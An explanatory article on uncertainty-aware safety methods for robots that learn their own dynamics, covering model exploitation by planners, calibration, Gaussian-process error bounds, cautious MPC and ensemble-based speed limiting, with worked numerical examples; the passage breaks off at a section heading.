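# Confidence-aware safety for robots that learn their dynamics

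## Why a robot needs to know when its model of motion is wrong

Confidence-aware safety is a group of methods for limiting what a robot does when its predictions of its own motion, learned from data, may be wrong. Any mobile robot, drone or robot arm must predict what a command will do before sending it to the motors. Engineers have traditionally written those predictions as equations from physics, which hold only under certain conditions. Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, point out that the usual equations for a wheeled robot assume that the wheels never slip. That may be reasonable at low speed on dry pavement, but not at high speed or on a slippery surface. Equations for drones may likewise miss how air behaves near the ground and walls.

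A neural network can learn these effects from recordings of the robot in motion. *Safe Robot Planning and Control Using Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning* (Fan, 2021) argues that robots working for long periods in new places have to learn, because the way they move changes. Fan also notes a reluctance to use neural networks where a failure would be dangerous, since people cannot easily see how a network arrives at its output. One response is to estimate how far off each prediction may be and restrict the robot accordingly. This idea predates modern networks. *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) proposed using a fitted model's uncertainty estimates to prevent catastrophic failures while a system was still learning to control its motion.

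### States, actions and model error

The state of a robot, written x, is a list of numbers describing its situation at one instant, such as its position, heading and speed. The action u is the command that goes to the motors. A learned dynamics model, written f̂, is a function fitted to recorded data that takes the present state and action and predicts the state one step later. The truth differs from the prediction by some amount:

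true next state = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u)

The term ε is the model error. It depends on the state and the action, so it might be a millimetre at walking pace on a dry floor and half a metre in a fast turn on a wet one. The robot can compute it only for moves it has already made.

Engineers often keep the physics they trust and learn only the rest. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), splits the true dynamics into a known part and an unknown part that the robot learns from data. Here f̂ stands for both parts together, and ε is whatever neither of them captures. Even if the model fits closely in the laboratory, ε can be large elsewhere, because the dynamics also depend on the surroundings, such as the friction of the floor. Marques and Berenson warn that a learned model can be wrong by any amount when states and actions are out of distribution, meaning unlike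 those in the training data.

### Why planning selects the errors

Many robots with learned models use model predictive control (MPC) to plan. At each step, the planner uses the model to predict where candidate sequences of actions would lead over a short horizon, and chooses the best sequence that respects the constraints. The robot executes only the first action, measures its new state and plans again. Replanning from the measured state removes part of the model error, but it can't help a robot that is already going too fast to stop.

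A planner that chooses the sequence with the best predicted outcome tends to overestimate that outcome. Every prediction contains some error, and the top-ranked sequence is more likely than the others to have a favourable one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 30 options, the overestimate grows to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An MPC planner may compare hundreds of sequences at every step. Similar sequences share much of their error, so these figures do not carry over exactly, but the bias has the same direction.

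Roboticists usually call the result model exploitation. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls it planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data.

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on recordings of five simulated tasks, with between one and five hours of data for each, and then ran an MPC planner on the networks in place of the simulator. On four of the tasks, the planner did almost as well as with the true dynamics. On the fifth, which used a humanoid body, it found actions that the model predicted would leave the humanoid floating in mid-air. In a task where the robot must swing a ball into a cup, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The network had learned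 that the ball and cup collide, and it predicted the collision when the researchers ran action sequences through it without planning, but the planner's search found a sequence for which the network predicted no collision.

The usual accuracy test therefore gives little warning, because it averages error over recorded motion, and that average is a poor guide to the error on the few inputs an optimiser will select. When Lutter and colleagues trained their networks to predict over longer stretches, the mean squared prediction error kept falling, but the planner's results got worse on two of the tasks.

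*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the true dynamics rank them the other way round. The paper proves that, over any sufficiently rich set of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true dynamics do or rates them all as equal. The proof covers finite numbers of states and actions, whereas real robots move continuously, and many reversals in ranking may be too small to matter.

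The paper's bound on the size of these reversals is more useful in practice. Let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the model's probability for an outcome and the true one, let H be the effective planning horizon in steps, and let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1. Then no reversal can exceed about δH². If δ is 0.001 and the horizon is 10 steps, the bound is 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10, or 1%. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is 10 out of 100, or 10%.

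Exploitation may not occur in every system. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual reward on Acrobot, a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and finds small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this is probably because the planner uses a short horizon and replans at every step, which fits the bound above. But this result covers only average reward on one task. The average difference can be small even if there are rare large errors, and one such error could make a robot near a wall hit it.

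### Two kinds of uncertainty

Before the robot acts, ε is unknown, and it can be unknown for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the motion itself, such as gusts of wind or uneven ground, and remains no matter how much data the robot records. A model that outputs only a typical amount of noise accounts for the aleatoric part. Marques and Berenson argue that this is not enough in a new environment, where the dynamics may have changed.

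A common way to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) used this method for planning. Each network trains on its own random resample of the recorded data and outputs a mean and a spread for the next state. The spread estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement between the networks estimates the epistemic uncertainty, because their predictions tend to converge in regions with plenty of data but can differ where data are missing.

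*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) treats epistemic uncertainty as a good stand-in for model error, assuming that the networks are flexible enough to represent the true motion. But if every network in the ensemble lacks some feature of the motion, they can all make the same error without disagreeing.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes different responses to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect information or to restrict where the robot operates in the meantime. Aleatoric uncertainty calls for control that tolerates the variation permanently.

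### Accuracy is different from calibration

An accurate model has small errors. An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the true next state falls inside the 95% regions 95% of the time. A region's coverage is the probability that it contains the true outcome. A model that is typically wrong by 1 cm but has a stated error of 1 mm is accurate but badly calibrated. A model that is typically wrong by 30 cm, with a stated error of 30 cm, may be well calibrated but is still useless for driving through a doorway. In the extreme case, as Marques and Berenson observe, a region that contains every possible state always has full coverage but gives a planner no information.

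A model can also be well calibrated on average yet overconfident in dangerous conditions. Suppose a robot spends 95% of its time on dry floor, where its 95% prediction regions contain the true outcome 99% of the time, and the rest on wet floor, where they contain it only 19% of the time. Overall coverage is exactly 95%. Wang and colleagues make the general point that good aggregate calibration does not guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical conditions. Conformal prediction, a method that turns past prediction errors into regions with guaranteed coverage, has the same problem.

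### The forms a gate can take

An uncertainty estimate makes a robot safer only if it changes what the robot does. A gate is any rule by which the estimate limits or changes the robot's actions. Gates take six main forms:

- A lower speed. The robot moves more slowly, or makes smaller movements, when the predicted uncertainty is high.
- A wider margin. The planner keeps a distance from obstacles as large as the predicted uncertainty, a technique called constraint tightening.
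- A cost on uncertain states. The planner subtracts a penalty for passing through them, so it will still cross an uncertain area if the gain is large enough.
- A ban on unfamiliar regions. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use ensemble disagreement to mark out a "sufficiently certain set" of states and actions, and do not trust the model's predictions outside it.
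- A switch to a backup controller, meaning a controller that engineers trust to keep the robot safe from a known set of states.
- A stop to gather data. In a cautious version the robot makes a few slow test movements before it goes on. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends a similar remedy during training: wherever a planner exploits the model, collect real data and retrain.

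These forms provide different levels of safety. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three: constraints that the robot always satisfies, constraints that it satisfies with a stated probability, and constraints that the method only encourages it to satisfy. A penalty on uncertain states by itself provides the weakest level. A margin can provide either of the stronger levels if the bound it relies on is correct.

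### A worked example

In an invented example, a cart is 2 m from a wall and must be able to stop before hitting it. Its learned model predicts that the deceleration under full braking is normally distributed with a mean of 4 m/s². A cart braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the highest speed from which it can stop within 2 m is √(4a).

If the planner uses the mean deceleration, it allows √16 = 4.0 m/s. At that speed the cart hits the wall half the time, because the brakes fall short of their mean half the time. A more careful planner uses the one-sided 95% lower bound, which the deceleration exceeds with 95% probability and which lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the bound is 3.18 m/s² and the planner allows 3.6 m/s. If the standard deviation is 1.5 m/s², the bound drops to 1.53 m/s² and the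 permitted speed to 2.5 m/s.

| Planner uses | Permitted speed | Collision risk if the true standard deviation is 0.5 | Collision risk if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 m/s | 50% | 50% |
| 95% bound, reported standard deviation 0.5 | 3.6 m/s | 5% | 29% |
| 95% bound, reported standard deviation 1.5 | 2.5 m/s | under 0.001% | 5% |

The cart has to drive 11% slower when the model's uncertainty is fairly small and 38% slower when it is large. If the larger spread is epistemic, say because nobody has tested the brakes on this floor, a few gentle test stops might bring the standard deviation down to 0.5 and the permitted speed back up to 3.6 m/s. If the floor is patchy, further tests will not help, and the cart has to stay at or below 2.5 m/s to keep the risk within 5%.

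The example also shows that a gate depends on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. If the model's standard deviation is 0.5 but the true value is 1.5, the cart drives at 3.6 m/s with a collision risk of about 29%, nearly six times the planner's stated risk. The gate has slowed the cart as designed, so the error isn't apparent until the cart brakes. Wang and colleagues describe the same failure in a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar scenes but still assigns high confidence to an incorrectly modelled braking distance.

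Over many approaches, the risk depends on where the spread in deceleration comes from. If the floor is patchy and each stop is an independent draw, a 29% risk per approach becomes a 97% chance of at least one collision in ten approaches. If the deceleration is instead fixed but unmeasured, the cart has a 29% chance of colliding on its first approach, and it would then collide on all the others.

### Progress against safety

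A robot can avoid every collision by staying still, so a low collision rate means little without some measure of what the robot got done. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), a review, attributes overly cautious control to methods that plan for worst-case disturbances or rely on probabilistic bounds. In the table, a cart whose true standard deviation is 0.5 but whose model gives 1.5 loses almost a third of its permitted speed and reduces risk more than required. Wang and colleagues want researchers to report violations together with task performance and the share of plans that the gate rejected or shortened.

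Excessive caution can also perpetuate itself, because it may keep the robot from collecting the data that would reduce its uncertainty. A cart limited to 2.5 m/s collects no data on braking from 3.6 m/s. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) addresses this by giving the robot a bonus, while it is learning, for visiting states where the ensemble is uncertain. This only makes sense where mistakes do little harm, so once the robot is deployed, the same uncertainty is used to make it more careful.

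A robot can perform well even when its training limits how far it trusts its learned model. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable one-wheeled robot that learned to race largely from experience simulated by its own learned model. Their method ended each simulated run once the model's uncertainty grew too large. After 11 minutes of real driving, the robot substantially outperformed a conventional MPC controller. But the method restricted the simulated practice, not the robot's speed on the track, so the result provides little evidence about how much performance is lost by restricting a moving robot when its model is uncertain.

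More data is the most promising way to recover the speed that a moving robot loses to a gate. In the method of Eisele and colleagues, the region where the model's uncertainty is low grows as the robot records more of its own motion, and the restrictions loosen accordingly. Whether this is safe again depends on calibration. The reported uncertainty must fall because the model has improved, not because the networks have converged on the same wrong predictions.

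## Error bounds from Gaussian processes, 2017 onward

Gaussian-process regression fits a function to data and attaches a standard deviation to every prediction. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's use in MPC back to 2003. In 2017, one research group used the standard deviation to certify a region of states from which a controller always brings the robot back, and another used it to set how far an MPC planner stays from its constraints.

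Both groups combined a physics model, h, with a learned correction. Let z stand for a state and an action together, and let g(z) be the difference between the true next state and the one h predicts. After each move, the robot can subtract h's prediction from the state it reached to get one noisy measurement of g. The Gaussian process uses these measurements to compute a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every z, including those the robot has never tried. The learned dynamics model is f̂ = h + μ, and the model error ε is g − μ plus any random disturbance. The standard deviation σ estimates the size of g − μ, the epistemic part of this error.

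### An example with one measurement

A Gaussian process needs a kernel, which is a formula for how similar the values of g at two points should be. The usual choice is the squared exponential, k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is a length-scale.

Suppose that g has mean 0 and variance 1 before any measurement, that the measurement noise has variance 0.01, and that the robot has made a single measurement, y. At a distance d from it:

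μ = k y / 1.01

σ² = 1 − k² / 1.01

At the measured point, k is 1 and σ is 0.10, about the size of the noise. One length-scale away, k is 0.61 and σ is 0.80. Three length-scales away, σ is back to 1.00 and μ is almost zero, so the robot has only its physics model and the uncertainty it started with.

| Distance from the measurement | σ if the length-scale is 1 | σ if the length-scale is 2 |
|---|---|---|
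| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If the engineer doubles the assumed length-scale, σ at a distance of 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.48 with no new data. A planner that keeps a margin of 2σ would cut it from about 1.6 to just under 1. If y was 0 and the true g at that distance is 1.5, only the wider margin covers the error. Engineers usually fit the length-scale to the same data by choosing the value that makes the measurements most likely, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can settle on a poor local optimum.

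With the kernel held fixed, σ depends on where the robot took its measurements, but not on the measured values y. If a robot drives onto ice and records a large error in its physics model, σ is therefore the same as if the measurement had agreed with the model.

### The bound and its assumptions

The theorem that turns σ into an error bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for all z

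The bound holds for all z together, so δ is the total chance that it fails at any state or action. A controller that is safe for every g within these limits is therefore safe for the robot's whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. A separate 95% guarantee for each step would be much weaker, because over 100 steps with independent failures, all 100 guarantees would hold only 0.6% of the time.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use this value for β:

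β = B + 4R √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, γ measures how much information the measurements could provide about g, and B is an upper limit on the norm of g, explained below. If B is 2, R is 0.1, γ is 10 and δ is 0.05, then β is 3.5. Raising the confidence level by cutting δ to 0.001 increases β only to 3.7, but a more cautious guess at B, 4 instead of 2, increases it to 5.5.

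The norm measures how large and how rough a function is, relative to the kernel. Every kernel defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), built by adding copies of the kernel with different centres and weights. With a prior variance of 1, a single copy with weight 3 has norm 3. Sharp changes need large weights that partly cancel. The lowest possible norm for a function that goes from +1 to −1 is 1.4 if the change happens over three length-scales, 2.3 over one length-scale, and 20 over a tenth of a length-scale. A jump, such as friction that drops at the edge of a wet patch, lies outside the space, so no bound B on the norm covers it.

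The bound treats g as fixed and only the noise as random. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the limit. This suits safety work because the guarantee does not depend on the robot being typical. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme values are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution. Noise that never exceeds a fixed size qualifies.

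The bound can remain valid even when the kernel is somewhat wrong. According to *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), this is true of a squared-exponential kernel if the assumed length-scale is shorter than the true one and B limits the norm as measured with the shorter length-scale. The shorter length-scale makes σ larger between measurements, which makes the robot slower or more restricted. The same paper gives a wider bound for a kernel that is wrong by a limited amount. Unlike the ordinary σ, this wider bound depends on the measured values.

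### Enlarging a stable region

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the bound to let a robot learn without leaving the states from which it can recover. Their method relies on a Lyapunov function v, which, like an energy, assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, a robot that starts in one of those states stays among them and eventually reaches the target. Control engineers call this set of states a region of attraction.

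With a learned model, the next value of v is itself uncertain. The method therefore requires even the worst case within the bound to be lower than the present value:

v(f̂(x, u)) + L β σ(x, u) < v(x) − (allowance for grid spacing)

L is the most that v can change per unit of change in the state. The computer can only check a grid of states, so the allowance covers the states in between. Suppose v is 1.00 now, the model predicts 0.85 next, L is 1, β is 2 and the allowance is 0.02. The state passes if σ is 0.05, because the worst case is 0.95, but fails if σ is 0.10, because the worst case rises to 1.05 even though the model predicts the same improvement.

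The algorithm starts from a controller that is known to be safe in a small region, and then repeats four steps:

1. Adjust the controller to improve its performance, with a penalty for failing the condition above.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid state with v up to c passes.
3. Among the actions whose worst-case outcome stays inside that region, choose the one whose outcome is most uncertain.
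4. Drive to that state with the present controller as the backup controller, try the action, and add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

New data reduce σ, so more states pass and the region grows. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimated region always lies inside the true one and that the experiments never take the robot out of it. Besides the conditions on g, it assumes that the robot can observe its full state and that the motion is deterministic, with noise only in the measurements, which rules out disturbances such as gusts of wind.

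The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to right it beyond a certain angle. They gave the algorithm a physics model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region, which they could check using the simulator. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final controller performed much better than the initial one.

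Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical intervals too conservative, so in the experiment they set β to 2 instead of using the theorem's value. They acknowledge that the resulting intervals hold with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states jointly. The stability argument depends on every grid state in the region passing correctly, so the result is evidence that a relaxed version of the method worked on one simulated machine.

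The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum described by an angle and a speed needs 10,000 grid states, and a drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴. The check doesn't have to run in real time, since the robot can keep using an already certified controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues also suggest refining the grid only where necessary.

### Cautious model predictive control

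Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, used the standard deviation for constraint tightening. Their planner has to satisfy chance constraints, which means that the robot must respect each limit with at least a chosen probability. If a wall stands at position b and the predicted position at some future step has standard deviation s, the planner requires

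predicted mean position ≤ b − q s

The multiplier q comes from the normal distribution. It is 2 for a probability of 97.7% and 3.1 for 99.9%. With s equal to 5 cm, the planner stays 10 cm from the wall in the first case and about 15 cm in the second.

It needs a value of s for every step of the plan. A Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the next state if the present state is known exactly. After the first step, however, the state is itself uncertain, and a normal distribution passed through a nonlinear function does not stay normal. The resulting distribution generally has no exact formula. Hewing and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution at every step, and compare three ways of choosing the mean and variance.

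The method that needs the least computation evaluates the Gaussian process only at the mean of the predicted state. This ignores how an error in the state changes the learned correction. Suppose the next position is x + g(x), the present standard deviation is 0.2 and the Gaussian process's own standard deviation is 0.1. This method gives 0.22 whatever the shape of μ, the Gaussian process's mean estimate of g. A Taylor approximation also uses the slope of μ. If the slope is −0.5, the learned effect pushes the robot back towards its predicted path and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the first method overestimates the uncertainty. If the slope is +0.5, the effect amplifies errors and the standard deviation is 0.32, which the first method underestimates.

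The third way, moment matching, computes the exact mean and variance, which is possible for squared-exponential kernels, but it loses the shape of the distribution. Scampicchio and colleagues give an example in which the true distribution has two peaks, which no single normal distribution can represent.

All three methods also treat the Gaussian process's errors at different steps as independent, a problem that an exact calculation at each step would not fix. Because g is one fixed function, a model that underestimates friction at one step will probably do so again at the next. Independent errors of 1 mm per step typically add up to about 5.5 mm after 30 steps, whereas the same 1 mm error repeated at every step adds up to 30 mm. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the independence assumption can severely degrade the uncertainty estimate along the path. Some methods avoid the assumption by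 sampling whole trajectories from the Gaussian process, but the computation required rises steeply with the length of the plan.

Hewing and colleagues accept that their approximations give up strict guarantees for speed. In 2018, Koller and colleagues chose guarantees over speed, using the error bound to construct ellipsoids that contain all the possible states.

### The underwater vehicle and the race cars

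Hewing and colleagues first simulated an underwater vehicle that had to pitch to 30°, return to level and then pitch to 45°, without falling more than 10° below the target angle. Their Gaussian-process controller began with no data about the vehicle's nonlinear friction, added a measurement every half second and kept the latest 30. A standard linear MPC controller broke the pitch limit at both changes of target. The Gaussian-process controller kept a margin from the limit while its predictions were uncertain, and it satisfied the constraints better. Its planner allowed each constraint a 2.28% chance of violation at each step, which permits up to an 80% chance of at least one violation over the 35-step horizon.

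The second test used remote-controlled miniature race cars on a real track. The researchers drove 20 laps with the physics model alone, trained the Gaussian process on 325 data points, and drove another 20 laps with the cautious controller. The cars had several small collisions with the track edges under the first controller and drove more consistently and safely under the second.

| | Physics model only | With Gaussian process |
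|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans computed within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The cautious controller was almost 7% faster on average, although the other one reached higher top speeds. The Gaussian process both corrected the cautious controller's predictions and widened its margins, so the wider margins may still have slowed it down. The comparison did not include a controller with the corrected predictions but no extra margin, which would have isolated the margin's effect on speed.

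The researchers also had to simplify the computation to plan every 20 ms. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so they summarised the data with 10 points placed along the previous plan. They also used that plan to compute the uncertainty, and tightened the constraints for only the first 20 of the 30 predicted steps. The margin was one standard deviation. If the error is normally distributed in two dimensions, a region of that size contains the true position only 39% of the time, although the same margin keeps the position on the safe side of a single straight edge 84% of the time. The improvement on the track was measured, but the method has no high-probability guarantee.

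### Nobody can read the norm off the data

The uniform bound would provide such a guarantee, but it requires the user to supply the norm bound B. Scampicchio and colleagues call this problem "largely unsolved" and say it is unclear how to verify a norm bound from data. They cite the fixed multiplier of Berkenkamp and colleagues as one of the heuristics that researchers use instead, and object that such heuristics leave safety-critical control without a theoretical guarantee.

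Data can show that B is too small, but not that it is large enough. The smoothest function through a set of noise-free measurements never has a larger norm than the true g, but g's norm could be much larger because g may have a sharp spike between two measurements. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports no known way to derive a norm bound from typical engineering knowledge, such as a robot's mass or top speed. The paper concludes that methods relying on such a bound cannot at present ensure safety in practice.

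The length-scale example shows how easily a fixed β can fail. A function that is 0 at the measurement and 1.5 at a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 1.9 if the length-scale is 1, and at least 3.2 if it is 2. An engineer who doubles the length-scale would therefore have to raise B, which would cancel the apparent gain in certainty. If β stays at 2, the robot uses the smaller σ without a guarantee that the error stays within the bound.

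*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured the consequences for SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying only settings the Gaussian process marks as safe. The researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and set β to 2, as earlier software had done, although the formula above would require a β of more than 10. A significant proportion of the functions fell outside the resulting bounds. In 10,000 runs of SafeOpt on a test function, 2,862 tried at least one unsafe setting. This rate does not carry over to robots because the functions were synthetic, but it shows that the heuristic can fail even when the kernel is correct and the noise well behaved.

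Setting B very high avoids this failure, but the robot then treats almost everything outside its data as dangerous and makes less progress. The survey's table of applications suggests how researchers have dealt with this trade-off. Seven entries have some guarantee for the robot or plant under control, and all seven are simulations. One of these guarantees covers stability but not constraints. None of the entries that ran on hardware, which include the race cars, a robot arm and quadrotors, has a guarantee that the constraints hold.

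### Replies and alternative bounds

One response is to estimate B. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) suggests simply multiplying the norm of the function fitted to the data by a safety factor greater than 1, but calls finding a reliable bound that is not overly cautious an open problem. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm separately in different regions, so that one rough region does not make the robot cautious everywhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. But a finite set of measurements is always consistent with functions of any larger norm, so each such proof needs a further assumption about g. Other work, including *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025),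 still takes B as given.

Another option is a Bayesian bound, which doesn't need the norm bound B. The version Scampicchio and colleagues describe treats g as a random draw from the Gaussian process's prior, the distribution assumed before any data. Later versions allow for an unknown length-scale or for outliers in the data. But the prior has to be right, and the stated probability is an average over all the functions the prior could produce, so it may not hold for a particular robot if its g is unusual. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) argues that a fixed, unknown function is often the better description in control. The survey likewise recommends non-Bayesian bounds wherever a robust guarantee is required.

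The Bayesian and norm-based bounds cover different functions, because a function drawn from the prior has, with probability one, no finite norm in the kernel's space. The Bayesian bound is therefore not simply a weaker version of the norm-based one.

Better formulas can at least make error bounds less conservative. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derive a tight bound for functions with several outputs, such as the components of a robot's next state, when the noise never exceeds a known size. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three bounds in the same simulated safe-control task. A bound from 2013 gave the lowest success rate, while the paper's own bound and one by Fiedler and colleagues did substantially better even with few data. Fiedler's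 bound led by less than 1.1% when data were few, and the paper's own bound did best once data were plentiful. The choice of formula can thus substantially affect the success rate, but even a tight bound guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold.

Scampicchio and colleagues also list conformal prediction among the alternatives, since it assumes neither a norm nor a prior. The two MPC applications they report used it to predict other agents' movements and assumed the robot's own dynamics were known perfectly.

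## Measuring doubt while the robot moves, 2017 to 2019

A Gaussian-process bound depends on a kernel and a norm limit that an engineer chooses before the robot moves. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and elsewhere worked on measures of uncertainty that need no norm limit and change with the robot's sensor data. One measure is the disagreement among several neural networks, which can rise before the robot acts. Another comes from comparing a model's predictions with what happened next, so it rises only after a prediction has failed.

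### Disagreement that lowers the speed

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) presents a method meant to let a drone and a radio-controlled car learn to avoid obstacles by trial and error, while hitting things only at low speed. It assumes the robot's dynamics are roughly known and learns the probability of a collision instead. Each neural network receives a small camera image and a planned sequence of commands, and outputs a score f. The logistic function, L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts this score into the probability that the robot will hit something within the planning horizon.

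To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the researchers measured the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. They also used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each evaluation, so that one network produces many slightly different scores. If m is the mean of all the scores and s is their standard deviation, the planner computes

p = L(m + λs)

cost = task cost + p c v²

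Here v is the planned speed, c weights collisions against the task, and λ sets how much the disagreement counts. Squaring the speed keeps the penalty for gentle collisions small. The planner adds s before converting the score to a probability because the conversion hides disagreement. Scores from −10 to −4, for example, all give probabilities below 2%.

As an invented example, let the task cost be (1.6 − v)², so the robot would fly at 1.6 m/s if there were no obstacles. Let c be 4, λ be 1 and the mean score be −3, and suppose for simplicity that the scores do not depend on speed. The speed that minimizes the total cost is then 1.6/(1 + 4p).

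| Disagreement, s | Collision probability used, p | Chosen speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.5 | 8% | 1.2 m/s |
| 3 | 50% | 0.5 m/s |

The networks' average prediction is the same in all three rows, but the robot slows to less than half speed when they disagree strongly.

In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s using 16-by-16-pixel images. With λ at zero, it approached the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. Higher values of λ lowered the crash speeds, but very high values also kept the quadrotor from reaching its target.

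Any penalty on speed might have had this effect, so the researchers replaced the disagreement term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 worsened task performance without making training safer. A constant of 100 made training much safer but performance much worse. Increasing c with λ at zero did not reduce collisions. This is good evidence that the benefit came from the robot slowing in the right places.

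The results on physical robots were more mixed. The researchers could run only five networks in real time, compared with 50 in simulation. A quadrotor learning to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s had substantially fewer collisions when λ was 2 than when it was zero, especially at higher speeds. But it took longer to approach the target speed, and its final performance was worse. A human pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision.

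The car trained for about 15 minutes per run, with a target speed of 1.2 m/s. It had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s when it used the disagreement, and it finished almost 70% of its final drives without a collision either way. Each setting had only two training runs, so the 13% difference could be due to chance.

Kahn and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates from a small number of networks are often inaccurate, and that dropout underestimates uncertainty. The robot may crash catastrophically if the estimates are too low, and it stays slow permanently if they are too high. The researchers suggest overly high estimates as one possible reason for the quadrotor's weaker final performance.

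### Recalibrating a model before planning

Kahn's multiplier λ is a setting that the user picks, and nothing ties it to the size of the networks' actual errors. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used recorded errors to correct a dynamics model's stated probabilities. Their procedure repeats five steps:

1. Run the robot with the present model and record what happens.
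2. Split all the recordings into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the dynamics model on the training set.
4. Compare the model's stated probabilities with the observed frequencies in the calibration set, and fit a function R that converts one into the other.
5. Plan with the corrected model.

Suppose a model gives 2 m as the 95th percentile of a robot's stopping distance, but 15% of the stops in the calibration set were longer than the 95th percentile the model predicted for them. R then changes 95% to 85%. To get a limit that holds 95% of the time, the planner must use a higher percentile of the original model, about the 99.5th if the errors are normally distributed and the model misestimates only their spread.

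The researchers tested recalibration on three simulated control tasks, using the probabilistic ensembles of Chua and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated version needed 50% fewer samples than the previous leading method and came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, recalibration made the uncertainty bounds narrower as well as more reliable, which can allow a robot to be less cautious.

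Another test was ordering perishable stock for a supermarket. Recalibration reduced the total of wasted and missing items from 20,506 to 16,793, a drop of 18%, although the paper's text reports 14%. The recalibrated planner wasted more items but ran out much less often.

None of these tests used a physical robot or measured collisions. Malik and colleagues discuss safety only as an extension, where they say a robot is more likely to fail if its 90% region for the next state is badly calibrated. They also acknowledge that planning with an uncalibrated model may work well if the model ranks the actions correctly. Correct ranking would not be enough to enforce a limit on collision probability, because that requires accurate probabilities.

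R also corrects only the average over the calibration set. The robot in the earlier example was overconfident only on wet floor, but its overall coverage was exactly right, so recalibration would change nothing at that level.

### A running belief about a model

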